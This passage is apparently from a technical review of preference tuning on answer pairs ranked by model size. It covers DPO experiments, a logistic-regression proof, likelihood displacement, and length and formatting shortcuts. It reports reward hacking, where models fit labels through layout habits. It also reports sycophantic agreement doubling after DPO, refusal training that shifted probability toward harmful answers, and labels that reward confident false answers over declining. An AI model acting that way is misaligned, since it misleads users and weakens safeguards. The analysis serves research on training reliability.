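1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does nothing.
2. Preference tuning on the pair still improves the model, to a level beyond the chosen answer.

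The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that every quality gap helps, and some gaps did not. It also assumes that the chosen answer is the better one. Heuristic labels don't guarantee this, so the claim that training tolerates false labels needs separate evidence.

### Two controlled tests

In the first test, Geng and colleagues defined an answer's quality as its number of bold section headings. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then counted the headings it wrote for new prompts that asked for bold sections.

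| Training | Answers used | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT | three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT | two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO | three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO | two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO | three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, but training it to prefer those answers to ones with two headings raised the number almost fourteenfold. The last two rows show that the direction of the preference caused the increase, since DPO on answers with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

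This kind of training can also go too far. In a sample that Geng and colleagues published, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. It had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but nothing in them showed when to stop. Every label in this test was correct, so the test shows that a model can go beyond its training answers, but not that it can tolerate false labels.

The second test did include false labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts, always taking the most probable next token. Geng and colleagues then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, although the smaller model's answer must have been better on some prompts. None of the chosen answers was better than what the larger model could already produce.

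Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small. Half of it came from IFEval, the instruction-following test, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points. *Olmo 3* reports a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated IFEval runs under its own test settings. The 1.1-point difference between the correct and reversed labels is therefore better evidence than the gain.

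### A proof for a simpler model

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Its true class is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed direction that the training procedure doesn't know. The accuracy of any classifier then depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between its parameters and $\theta^*$:

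$$
\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}.
$$

There are three classifiers: a student with cosine $\alpha_0$, a better teacher with $\alpha_c$ and a worse teacher with $\alpha_r$. For each input, both teachers name a class, and training makes the student prefer the better teacher's answer $y_c$ to the worse teacher's $y_r$. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].
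$$

The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. Subtracting the gradient for the weaker teacher's answer $y_r$ from the gradient for the better teacher's answer $y_c$ cancels the $\sigma$ terms, so each example moves the student along $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. The student therefore doesn't change when the teachers agree, and moves towards the better teacher's answer when they disagree, even if that answer is wrong.

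For a teacher with parameters $\theta$, the average of $y\,x$ over all inputs is $\theta / (\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert\theta\rVert)$. The average update is therefore proportional to the difference between the two teachers' directions,

$$
v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}, \qquad \langle v, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0.
$$

As long as one teacher is better than the other, the average update has a component towards the truth, however bad both are.

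That component alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because $v$ also contains the teachers' errors. Scale the student's parameters $\theta_0$ to length one and take a small step along $v$. The student's cosine with the truth changes at the rate $\langle v,\theta^*\rangle - \alpha_0\langle\theta_0,v\rangle$. Splitting $\theta_0$ and $v$ into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it, marked $\perp$, turns this rate into

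$$
\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0 \langle \theta_0^{\perp}, v^{\perp} \rangle .
$$

The student improves at first when $\kappa > 0$. The first term, the useful part, grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second term, the shared error, is large when the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's mistakes.

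### A worked example

If a student is right 80% of the time and two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The useful part is then $(0.59 - 0.31)(1 - 0.81^2)$, or about 0.096.

The size of the shared error depends on the number of dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so random errors in the teachers barely overlap with the student's. For a student of length one, Geng and colleagues show that at least a share $1-\delta$ of randomly drawn teacher pairs will satisfy $\kappa > 0$ once $d$ exceeds

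$$
d^* = 2\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\left(\frac{\alpha_0\big(\sqrt{1-\alpha_c^2}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_r^2}\big)}{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}\right)^2 + 1 .
$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1,600 dimensions, which the paper rounds up to 2,000. The threshold rises quickly when the gap between the teachers is small or the student is strong. Teachers with accuracies of 61% and 60% would need about 164,000 dimensions, and a student with 95% accuracy would need about 479,000 with the original teachers. These bounds are cautious, and many pairs would work with far fewer dimensions.

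If the teachers' errors in this example are random, about 39% of the labels that affect training are wrong. The teachers disagree on about 44% of inputs, made up of 27% where the better teacher is right and 17% where it is wrong. The student still improves because the true labels outnumber the false ones and the errors have no common direction.

The improvement is tiny, though. Even with no shared error, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Further training along $v$ lowers it, and if training never stopped, it would fall to about 57%, below either teacher's accuracy. The theorem therefore includes a limit on training length.

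### The assumption behind the proof

The result for most teacher pairs depends on the assumption that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Curci and colleagues argue that two fixed language models differ in systematic ways, which would violate that assumption. More data reduces the noise from individual examples but can't correct $v$. If $v$ points towards the student's own mistakes, a larger dataset only makes training follow $v$ more exactly.

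There is another reason to doubt that the errors are random. If they were, briefly imitating the 70% teacher would raise the student to about 81.8%, a larger gain than the contrast could give. But in the language-model experiments, imitating weaker answers usually did harm, so the errors of real models probably overlap.

Overlap between the models' errors may even give the contrast its advantage over imitation. In the example, imitation hurts from the first step if the cosine between the teacher's error and the student's is above about 0.53. But an error that both teachers make equally cancels out of $v$. Two models from one family probably share many errors, so subtracting one from the other could remove faults that imitation would pass on. The theorem doesn't establish this, but such cancellation would explain why DPO can help when SFT on the same chosen answers hurts.

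### Where training stops helping

In the theorem, a wider gap between the teachers always makes the useful part larger, but in the Qwen 2.5 experiments of Geng and colleagues, the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points. Under the simple model of label errors, with a standard deviation of 0.8, 25% to 31% of the labels would still be wrong at that gap.

The original Tülu 3 data, which a judge labelled, follows the same curve, so the levelling-off isn't limited to labels based on size. One possible cause is the loss, since DPO pushes less on a pair once the model orders it confidently, whereas the theorem's loss pushes equally hard throughout. Wider gaps may only provide pairs that the model soon orders confidently.

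Even the chosen answers became less probable during training on the two Qwen pairs that did harm, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. DPO allows it because the loss depends only on how probable the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one. The probability the chosen answer loses must go to other answers, and the damage depends on which ones.

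Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with single-token answers to prompts that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

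Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable when the model's internal state lines up with its vector. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their two vectors. The negative meaning that they share largely cancels, and what remains can point towards "Yes". For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with

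$$
\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2 ,
$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with a high score contributed most to the displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this.

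The subtraction can therefore remove shared strengths as well as shared faults. This fits what Geng and colleagues suspect, that the 72B pairs pushed the trained model away from good behaviour. However, the pairs that rank 32B answers over 14B answers also come from two strong models, and training on them didn't leave the model worse than before. Strength and similarity alone therefore don't predict which pairs will fail.

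*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports another failure, with ZeroSearch agents. These agents train with a language model that simulates a search engine, instead of a real one, and gradually makes the task harder. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B agent's answers to the 3B agent's lowered its F1 score on MuSiQue by 1.3 points. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The researchers suspect that the two agents trained with different simulators and so learned different habits, which would mean that they differed in more than ability. They saw a similar failure with SSRL, another method that trains agents without a search engine.

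This explanation is untested, and the drop may be partly due to chance. In the same study, the MuSiQue scores of models built from several pairs varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between training runs that differed only in random seed.

A training run can fail for reasons other than bad pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the size-labelled pairs made for Olmo 3's 7B Think model. At first, Instella scored lower than it had after SFT. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The developers had left on two mechanisms that spread the work evenly among the experts, and these changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With both off, the figure was 5%, and DPO on the same pairs improved helpfulness without harming reasoning.

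### Label accuracy and the size of the gain

If label accuracy determined how much a model learns, sets of pairs with similar accuracy should produce similar gains. The next table shows the label accuracy from the answer-key audit in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* alongside the results of training Qwen3-8B on each set. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5 on four reasoning benchmarks and 50.7 on seven search benchmarks.

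| Task | Pair | Label right, where the key can tell | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, 7B over 1.5B | 66.3% | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | Qwen 3, 4B over 1.7B | 66.8% | +2.2 |
| Reasoning | Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 66.7% | +0.8 |
| Search | Search-R1, 7B over 3B | 88.2% | +3.0 |
| Search | Qwen 3, 4B over 1.7B | 89.0% | +2.2 |
| Search | AceSearcher, 7B over 3B | 84.5% | +1.2 |
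| Search | Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 89.1% | +0.2 |

The three reasoning sets had almost the same label accuracy, but the largest gain was nearly six times the smallest. Among the search sets, the one with the most accurate labels produced the smallest gain. The models that wrote the answers also differed in strength, and only about a fifth of the answer pairs could be checked against the key. Even so, label accuracy was a poor guide to how useful a pair of models would be.

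The content of the answers seems to matter more. The researchers had a language model classify the behaviour of the trained search agents on 500 MuSiQue questions, and checked its classifications themselves. Before training, Qwen3-8B verified information in 57.2% of cases and adapted its search in 23.6%. Training on the Search-R1 pairs raised adaptive search to 88.9% but reduced verification to 5.3%. The Qwen 3 pairs had the opposite effect, raising verification to 75.9% and reducing adaptive search to 14.7%. Both sets raised the average score, but each made one useful behaviour less common.

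If each set of pairs has its own errors, combining what a model learns from several sets should cancel some of them. Each training run produced an adapter, a small set of added weights. On search, the four adapters scored 52.4 on average, and a single adapter made by averaging their weights scored 56.9. On reasoning, three adapters scored 75.1 on average and their merged adapter scored 76.5, though the best single adapter reached 77.2. Training one model on all the search pairs together gave only 52.8, so the benefit came from combining the weights after training and not just from more varied data.

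Training on these pairs can also give a model behavior nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with users too readily, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the size-labelled pairs led to a higher rate than training only on the pairs a GPT model judged.

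### When the preferred answer is wrong

Lee and colleagues tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters. They had Nemotron-4B write several solutions to each of 3,500 mathematics problems and used these to build four preference datasets: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They trained Nemotron-8B on each dataset with DPO.

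All four versions improved the model's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one that trained it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. Preferring correct to incorrect solutions raised the score most, and preferring one incorrect solution to another raised it least. On science and other academic questions, the two versions that rejected incorrect solutions scored 57.3% and 57.1%, while the two that rejected correct solutions scored 56.7% and 56.6%. Lee and colleagues take this slight difference to mean that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

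They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the correctness of the final answer. That could explain why pairs of wrong answers are useful, since one wrong solution can be better reasoned than another. This conclusion fits less well with the improvement from training the model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. Incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so this training should have made the model reason worse.

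Some of the improvement may therefore come from the training procedure itself. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing version of the model from shortly before training converged, which could raise all four scores. Training on a fifth dataset with randomly assigned labels would have shown how much of the gain did not depend on the preferences.

The result is consistent with the loss of 0.7 points that Geng and colleagues saw when they reversed their labels. Their reversal trained the model to prefer a smaller model's answers, including everything that made those answers worse. Lee and colleagues reversed only the preference for a correct final answer, and the same model had written both solutions. Reversing a label does the most harm when the two answers differ consistently in quality.

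Another experiment supports the importance of reasoning quality more directly. Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs in which s1 32B's solution was preferred to s1 3B's. They had an LLM judge rate both solutions on five qualities, then trained a model on the pairs with the widest gaps in ratings. With 5,000 such pairs, the model scored within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached on hard mathematics problems with the full set. Selecting pairs by how well each step followed from the previous one worked most consistently. That quality is hard to separate from the soundness of the overall plan, because 87% of the 1,000 pairs with the widest gaps were the same for both. They also didn't compare the selected pairs with a random sample of the same size, so the smaller set may have worked partly because the full set had more pairs than the model needed.

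## Length and formatting that reveal which model wrote the answer

When one larger and one smaller model write all the answers in a dataset, knowing which model wrote an answer reveals its label. If the two models have recognisable habits, such as writing longer answers, using more headings or putting the final result in a box, the trained model can fit the labels without learning anything about quality. Curci and colleagues see this as the main flaw of datasets built from a single pair of models. Such habits are spurious features, meaning that they predict the label but training shouldn't teach them. They differ from the random errors in the theorem of Geng and colleagues because a habit pushes training in the same direction in pair after pair.

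### How well a habit predicts the label

Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a heading. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's answers that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's answers. To guess a label from this feature alone, pick the answer that has it, and toss a coin if both answers have it or neither does. The guess is right with probability

$$
P(\text{only chosen}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both or neither}).
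$$

Either only the chosen answer has the feature, or only the rejected one does, or there is a tie. These probabilities add up to one, so the expression equals

$$
\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big].
$$

Adding the probability that both answers have the feature to each term in the brackets turns them into $p_c$ and $p_r$ and leaves the difference unchanged. If the rejected model shows the feature more often, the better guess is the answer without it, so only the size of the gap matters:

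$$
\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert .
$$

Suppose the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. If the two write independently, only the chosen answer has a heading in 56% of pairs, only the rejected one does in 6%, and the other 38% are ties. Picking the answer with a heading, and guessing at random on ties, is therefore right in 75% of pairs. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the derivation above holds without it.

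The same formula applies to correctness. In the answer-key audit from *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, correctness predicted at most about 58% of the labels, so a heading habit like the one above would predict them far better.

Adding more pairs doesn't reduce $p_c - p_r$, which is a fixed property of the two models, and only makes the habit easier to detect. Unless stronger models generally share the habit, drawing the answers from a pool of models weakens its link to the label, because the habit then appears in both chosen and rejected answers.

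An average over the whole dataset can also hide formatting differences between the models. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics, where the larger model writes numbered lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. On all other prompts, the rates are reversed. The gaps are +0.6 in mathematics and −0.6 elsewhere, and over the whole dataset each model uses lists half the time. A single rule about lists would be right 50% of the time, the same as chance. Within each half, though, lists predict the label with 80% accuracy. A language model can easily distinguish a mathematics problem from a request for a poem, so it can learn a separate rule for each half.

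A formatting shortcut can do harm even if the formatting itself is harmless. If layout is enough to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, the model can soon order the pairs with confidence. The DPO gradient on those pairs then becomes small, so the model learns little more from them about correctness.

### Measured lengths and benchmark results

Curci and colleagues compared a judge-labelled dataset, made for training OLMo2-1B-SFT, with five versions that kept its prompts but took the answers from a single pair of models. They measured length in characters. The table's last two columns give the change in average benchmark score after DPO, in percentage points. One is for OLMo2-1B-SFT on four benchmarks, and the other averages the changes for four other models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks.

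| Answers | Chosen answer longer | Median difference | OLMo2-1B-SFT | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | 55.3% | 64 | +4.80 | +2.54 |
| Qwen 3, 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3, 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87.0% | 723 | −0.53 | +0.52 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 | −0.88 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 | −0.44 | +0.95 |

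For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, always picking the longer answer would match more than 80% of the labels. For the OLMo 2 pairs, length barely predicts the label, and the larger model's answer is slightly more often the shorter one.

For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the five single-pair results average −0.14 points. On the other four models, 17 of the 20 single-pair runs raised the average score, mostly by a little. The original data still did much better on three of these four models. The exception was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gained 0.52 points from the original data, 0.53 from the OLMo 2 pair (32B over 1B) and 0.80 from the Gemma pair.

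Length doesn't explain which model pairs did badly. OLMo 2 7B over 1B gave the worst result on OLMo2-1B-SFT, while OLMo 2 32B over 1B gave the best result on the other four models. The chosen answers had no length advantage in either pair.

The OLMo 2 pairs may have failed on OLMo2-1B-SFT for a simpler reason. Their rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the model being trained, which solves 67.5% of GSM8K problems compared with 51.9% for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Training therefore pushed the model away from answers like those it should have been learning to write. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the modest results on the other models.

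About half of the original data's lead on those four models came from IFEval, the instruction-following test. IFEval scores rose by an average of 9.5 points with the original data and 1.5 with single pairs. A style shortcut could explain this gap, but so could a judge that rewarded answers for following exact instructions.

### Telling the models apart by layout

Since length couldn't explain the OLMo 2 results, Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. They recorded 11 features of each answer to the GSM8K problems, such as bold text, bullet points, numbered lists, boxed results and the string of hash signs that marks the final answer in GSM8K's own solutions. They then used logistic regression to test whether these features alone could distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

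They report the classifier's performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random chosen answer higher than a random rejected one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The classifier reached 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, and 100% on a second pair that they picked as an extreme case.

Both results come from mathematics prompts, where answers have a predictable form and a model's habits can appear in many places. A classifier might do worse on advice or stories. Curci and colleagues deliberately left out length, but one of the 11 features counts backslashes and dollar signs, which increase as a worked solution gets longer. They give no AUROC for the original dataset, so it's unclear how much of the separation is specific to single pairs.

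Some of these markers may also be part of a good answer. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker the task required would appear in both models' answers and so would not help tell them apart. That holds only if both models follow the required format equally well. A larger model may follow it more reliably, and the marker would then separate the two models because one is better at the task.

Their other evidence is that training accuracy was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the original data, while benchmark scores improved less. Training accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implied reward, which in DPO depends on how much more probable the model has become to give that answer since training began. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets better at satisfying the training objective without getting better at the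 tasks.

The researchers reason that the prompts and the underlying quality difference were the same in both settings, so the extra accuracy must come from something else. But they had regenerated the answers, and the quality gap between Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B may not match the gap in the original data. A wider gap would also make pairs easier to order, as would labeling them by a fixed rule, because a judge's labels include close calls that could have gone either way. High training accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. It is more suspicious when benchmark scores are flat and the runs are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. Higher rates badly damaged models trained on single pairs, sometimes leaving them worse than before training, so the researchers extended their search to lower rates.

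The missing experiment would add or remove a habit while keeping the rest of each answer the same. Curci and colleagues consider this impractical for a large, varied dataset, because the relevant habits differ between kinds of prompt and nobody can list them all in advance. Their results show that layout can reveal the label and that the models trained on such data improved little, but the link between the two is still an inference.

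A trained model doesn't always pick up a trait that predicts the preference label. For its search tasks, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* removed badly formatted answers from the chosen side only, so good formatting predicted the label. Yet in early trials, DPO lowered the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. After a switch to ORPO, which also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, the share returned to 97%.

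### Why did single pairs work elsewhere?

Geng and colleagues also used one pair of models, and their best dataset matched Tülu 3's judge-labelled data. Their length statistics look very different from those of the Qwen 3 and Gemma pairs. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 709 | 777 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 777 | 1,318 |
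| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 779 | 1,041 |
| Tülu 3 original | 444 | 441 |

In all three single-pair datasets, the chosen answers were shorter on average. Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated text until they reached the length limit.

These averages don't show how often the chosen answer was the longer one. If every chosen answer had 709 tokens, while 90% of the rejected ones had 600 and the other 10% had 2,400, the rejected answers would average 780 tokens, yet the chosen answer would be longer in nine pairs out of ten. Length could therefore have been a strong clue in these datasets too, whether the chosen answer was usually the longer or the shorter one.

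Variety of phrasing was another clue to which model wrote an answer. In the best dataset, the chosen answers contained 6.6 million distinct two-token sequences and the rejected ones 5.1 million, a difference of 30%. In the Tülu 3 data, the difference was 1%. If endless repetition caused this, the clue was useful, because a model should learn not to repeat itself. Curci's team discarded every answer that hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. This kept cut-off answers from distorting the comparison, but it may also have removed some of the clearest examples of repetition.

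The two studies differ in several other ways:

- **Trained model.** Geng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that had been through SFT only. The clearest failure in the other study was on a model with 1 billion, though some of its other models were about as large as Geng's.
- **Prompts.** Geng's main experiments used Tülu 3's prompts, and the other study used those made for OLMo2-1B-SFT.
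- **Answer sources.** Neither study tested the other's pairs of models.
- **Choice of settings.** Geng and colleagues reported the best of five runs for their main result, while Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation questions.

Both studies used the same loss, the version of DPO that divides by answer length. Differences in sampling may matter. Curci and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable wording and so makes its habits more regular. But Geng's team always took the most probable token for at least their Llama pairs, which should have made habits even more regular.

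One of Geng's experiments bears on the shortcut. GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset and reversed 19.5% of the labels. If the reversals were unrelated to a given habit, they would shrink the habit's gap between chosen and rejected answers to 61% of its former size, because each reversed label cancels an unreversed one. A feature that had predicted 75% of the labels would then predict about 65%. If shortcuts had been hurting the model, weakening them should have helped, but the average score fell by half a point. The test is imperfect because GPT-4o has its own biases, but it suggests that shortcuts did little damage in that dataset.

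The generators alone can't explain the different outcomes, because the same pair has worked in one setting and not in another. Preferring Qwen 3 32B to Qwen 3 0.6B added only 0.67 points to OLMo2-1B-SFT's average. *Olmo 3* describes a test of the same pair on an early 7-billion-parameter Think model, this time with the generators' written reasoning included. The Think model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.3 to 72.9, and its score on AIME 2025 rose from 58.8 to 66.3.

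That model's IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, which fits the weak instruction-following results in Curci's study. But in Geng's best run, the score rose from 71.3 to 78.6, almost as much as it did with Tülu 3's own data. So single pairs don't always lead to weak instruction following.

Long reasoning may give a model more to learn from than layout does, or a larger model may be better able to use the difference in quality. Nobody has separated these explanations. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on Geng's Qwen 2.5 answers, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the Qwen 3 and Gemma answers, would show whether the trained model or the source of the answers matters more.

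### From longer chosen answers to a wordier model

A reward model can pick up length very quickly. Suppose it could see only which of two answers was longer, and the longer one was chosen in a share $p$ of the pairs. Its loss would be lowest if it scored the longer answer higher by

$$
\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.
$$

With the 81.7% figure for the Qwen 3 4B-over-0.6B pairs, the best difference in reward is 1.5 points, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.48. The model can make this much progress without using the content of the answers. For OLMo 2 7B over 1B, the best difference is close to zero.

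Reinforcement learning can turn a moderate preference for longer answers in the data into a general tendency to write long ones. The reward model has learned that longer answers are usually better, so the language model can increase its reward on every prompt by writing more.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of such training came from length. The longer answer was chosen most often in the prompt-labelled data, at 63.1% of RLCD's helpfulness pairs. It was chosen in 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs, which answer technical questions and are labelled by votes, and in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, where humans chose between answers to questions. After PPO, average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and 59 to 94 on RLCD.

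Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the rise in reward was due to length. Only 27% of the rise remained on RLCD, and 2% on WebGPT. On Stack Exchange, 53% remained, possibly because answers there were already near the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On RLCD, the model trained this way beat its starting point in 64% of comparisons, against 63% for the model trained with the real reward model. LLM judges made these comparisons, and they may have favoured length themselves. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, though, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text but won only 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving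 away from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to fill the extra space with description.

One way to balance the data by length is to remove pairs until the longer and shorter answers are chosen equally often at every length difference. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, though the reward models also became less accurate. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, possibly because prompt-labelled answers differ in other ways that go along with length, such as how much detail they give.

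Longer answers aren't always preferred. Refusals are often both short and harmless, and in a separate test on human judgments of harmlessness, the reward model slightly favoured shorter answers and PPO didn't make outputs longer.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can have the same effect. In the original version of DPO, an answer's implied reward is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token 1% more probable, a 500-token answer gains about five points before scaling by $\beta$, and a 100-token answer gains about one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces DPO's wordiness to this sum, which gives too much weight to long chosen answers and too little to short, sound ones. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, DPO lengthened outputs on all three datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.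 Dividing by length removes the advantage of a longer sum, but the longer answer is still the one labeled as chosen.

More recent studies have found that layout can matter more than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and LLM judges preferred the structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%, and links these biases to patterns in training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier findings that human annotators also commonly favour lists, emojis and bold text.

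Some newer reward models err in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took correct answers to school mathematics questions and used a language model to expand them to an average of 477 words. An older reward model scored the longer versions higher, while some of the best current ones scored them lower, although the answers were still correct.

Training on preference pairs can make answers wordier, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same growth in length when the reward comes from a rubric. In those rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

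All of these findings concern judges, rubrics and reward models, which tend to favour long, structured text. A size label is based only on which model is larger, so its effect on length depends on how the two models happen to write. In the data of Curci and colleagues, the label favoured the longer answer in 87.0% of the Gemma 2 pairs but in only 43.8% of the pairs from OLMo 2 32B and 1B. In the reasoning traces that Lee and colleagues collected, an LLM judge rated the chosen models' writing as less padded than that of s1 3B, by 0.53 points when the chosen model was s1 7B and by 1.34 when it was Nemotron-49B.

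Replacing a capability ordering with a judge can make the trained model wordier. When Geng and colleagues replaced their size-based labels with labels from GPT-4o, the trained model's answers grew by about 200 characters.

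## Confident errors, lost caution and weaker safety

A larger model can differ from a smaller one in behavior as well as in knowledge and formatting. It may answer questions that the smaller model declines, sound more confident, or comply with requests that the smaller model would refuse. Ranking answers by model size labels all of these behaviors as better. Verbosity mostly wastes the reader's time, but these behaviors can mislead people or help someone do harm.

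### When only the larger model answers

Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 factual questions. The larger one answers 90% of them and declines the rest, for example by writing "I don't know". Of the answers it gives, 60% are right. The smaller model declines 40% of the questions. If the two models' choices are independent, the pairs divide like this:

| | Smaller model answers | Smaller model declines |
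|---|---|---|
| **Larger model answers** | 540 | 360 |
| **Larger model declines** | 60 | 40 |

The labels rank answering above declining in 360 pairs, and the chosen answer is false in 144 of them. They rank declining higher in only 60 pairs.

Whether the 360 labels do harm on balance depends on how bad a false answer is. If a right answer scores one point, declining scores zero and a false answer loses one point, the chosen answers score 216 − 144 = 72 points more than declining would. If a false answer loses two points, they score 72 points less. The developers of a quiz game and of a medical assistant could reasonably disagree about whether the same labels do harm. The labels wouldn't help either of them teach a model *when* to decline, because the label is the same for the 216 right answers and the 144 false ones.

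Assuming independence probably makes the example look too favourable. The smaller model is likely to decline the harder questions, and the larger model will be wrong more often on those. If only 40% of the larger model's answers to them are right, 216 of the 360 chosen answers are false.

Answering is also an easy habit to learn. Always picking the model that answers would predict 65% of the labels, by the formula for spurious features. Correctness would predict only 62% if the smaller model is right in half of its answers. The habit of answering applies to every question, whereas a fact learned from one pair rarely helps with the next.

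If the larger model were the more cautious one, the labels would instead train the model to decline more often.

### ALMoST and "I don't know"

In ALMoST, the keyword filter removed answers containing "I don't know". Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about the most widely spoken language in South America. The second-ranked generator, with 30 billion parameters, wrote that it didn't know offhand and would do a quick web search. Two smaller models answered Spanish. The filter discarded the larger model's reply, which would otherwise have ranked above both of the others.

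The discarded reply wasn't honest either, because the model couldn't search the web. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* argues that a model should be honest about its own abilities instead of imitating a humble expert. The filter kept the top-ranked answer, although that answer wrongly added 17.7 million Spanish speakers to 410 million and got 537 million.

Discarding an answer removes it from both sides of the pairs, so the filter removed most of the evidence about when declining is right. Unlike the 360 pairs in the example above, it didn't teach the reward model that "I don't know" is bad.

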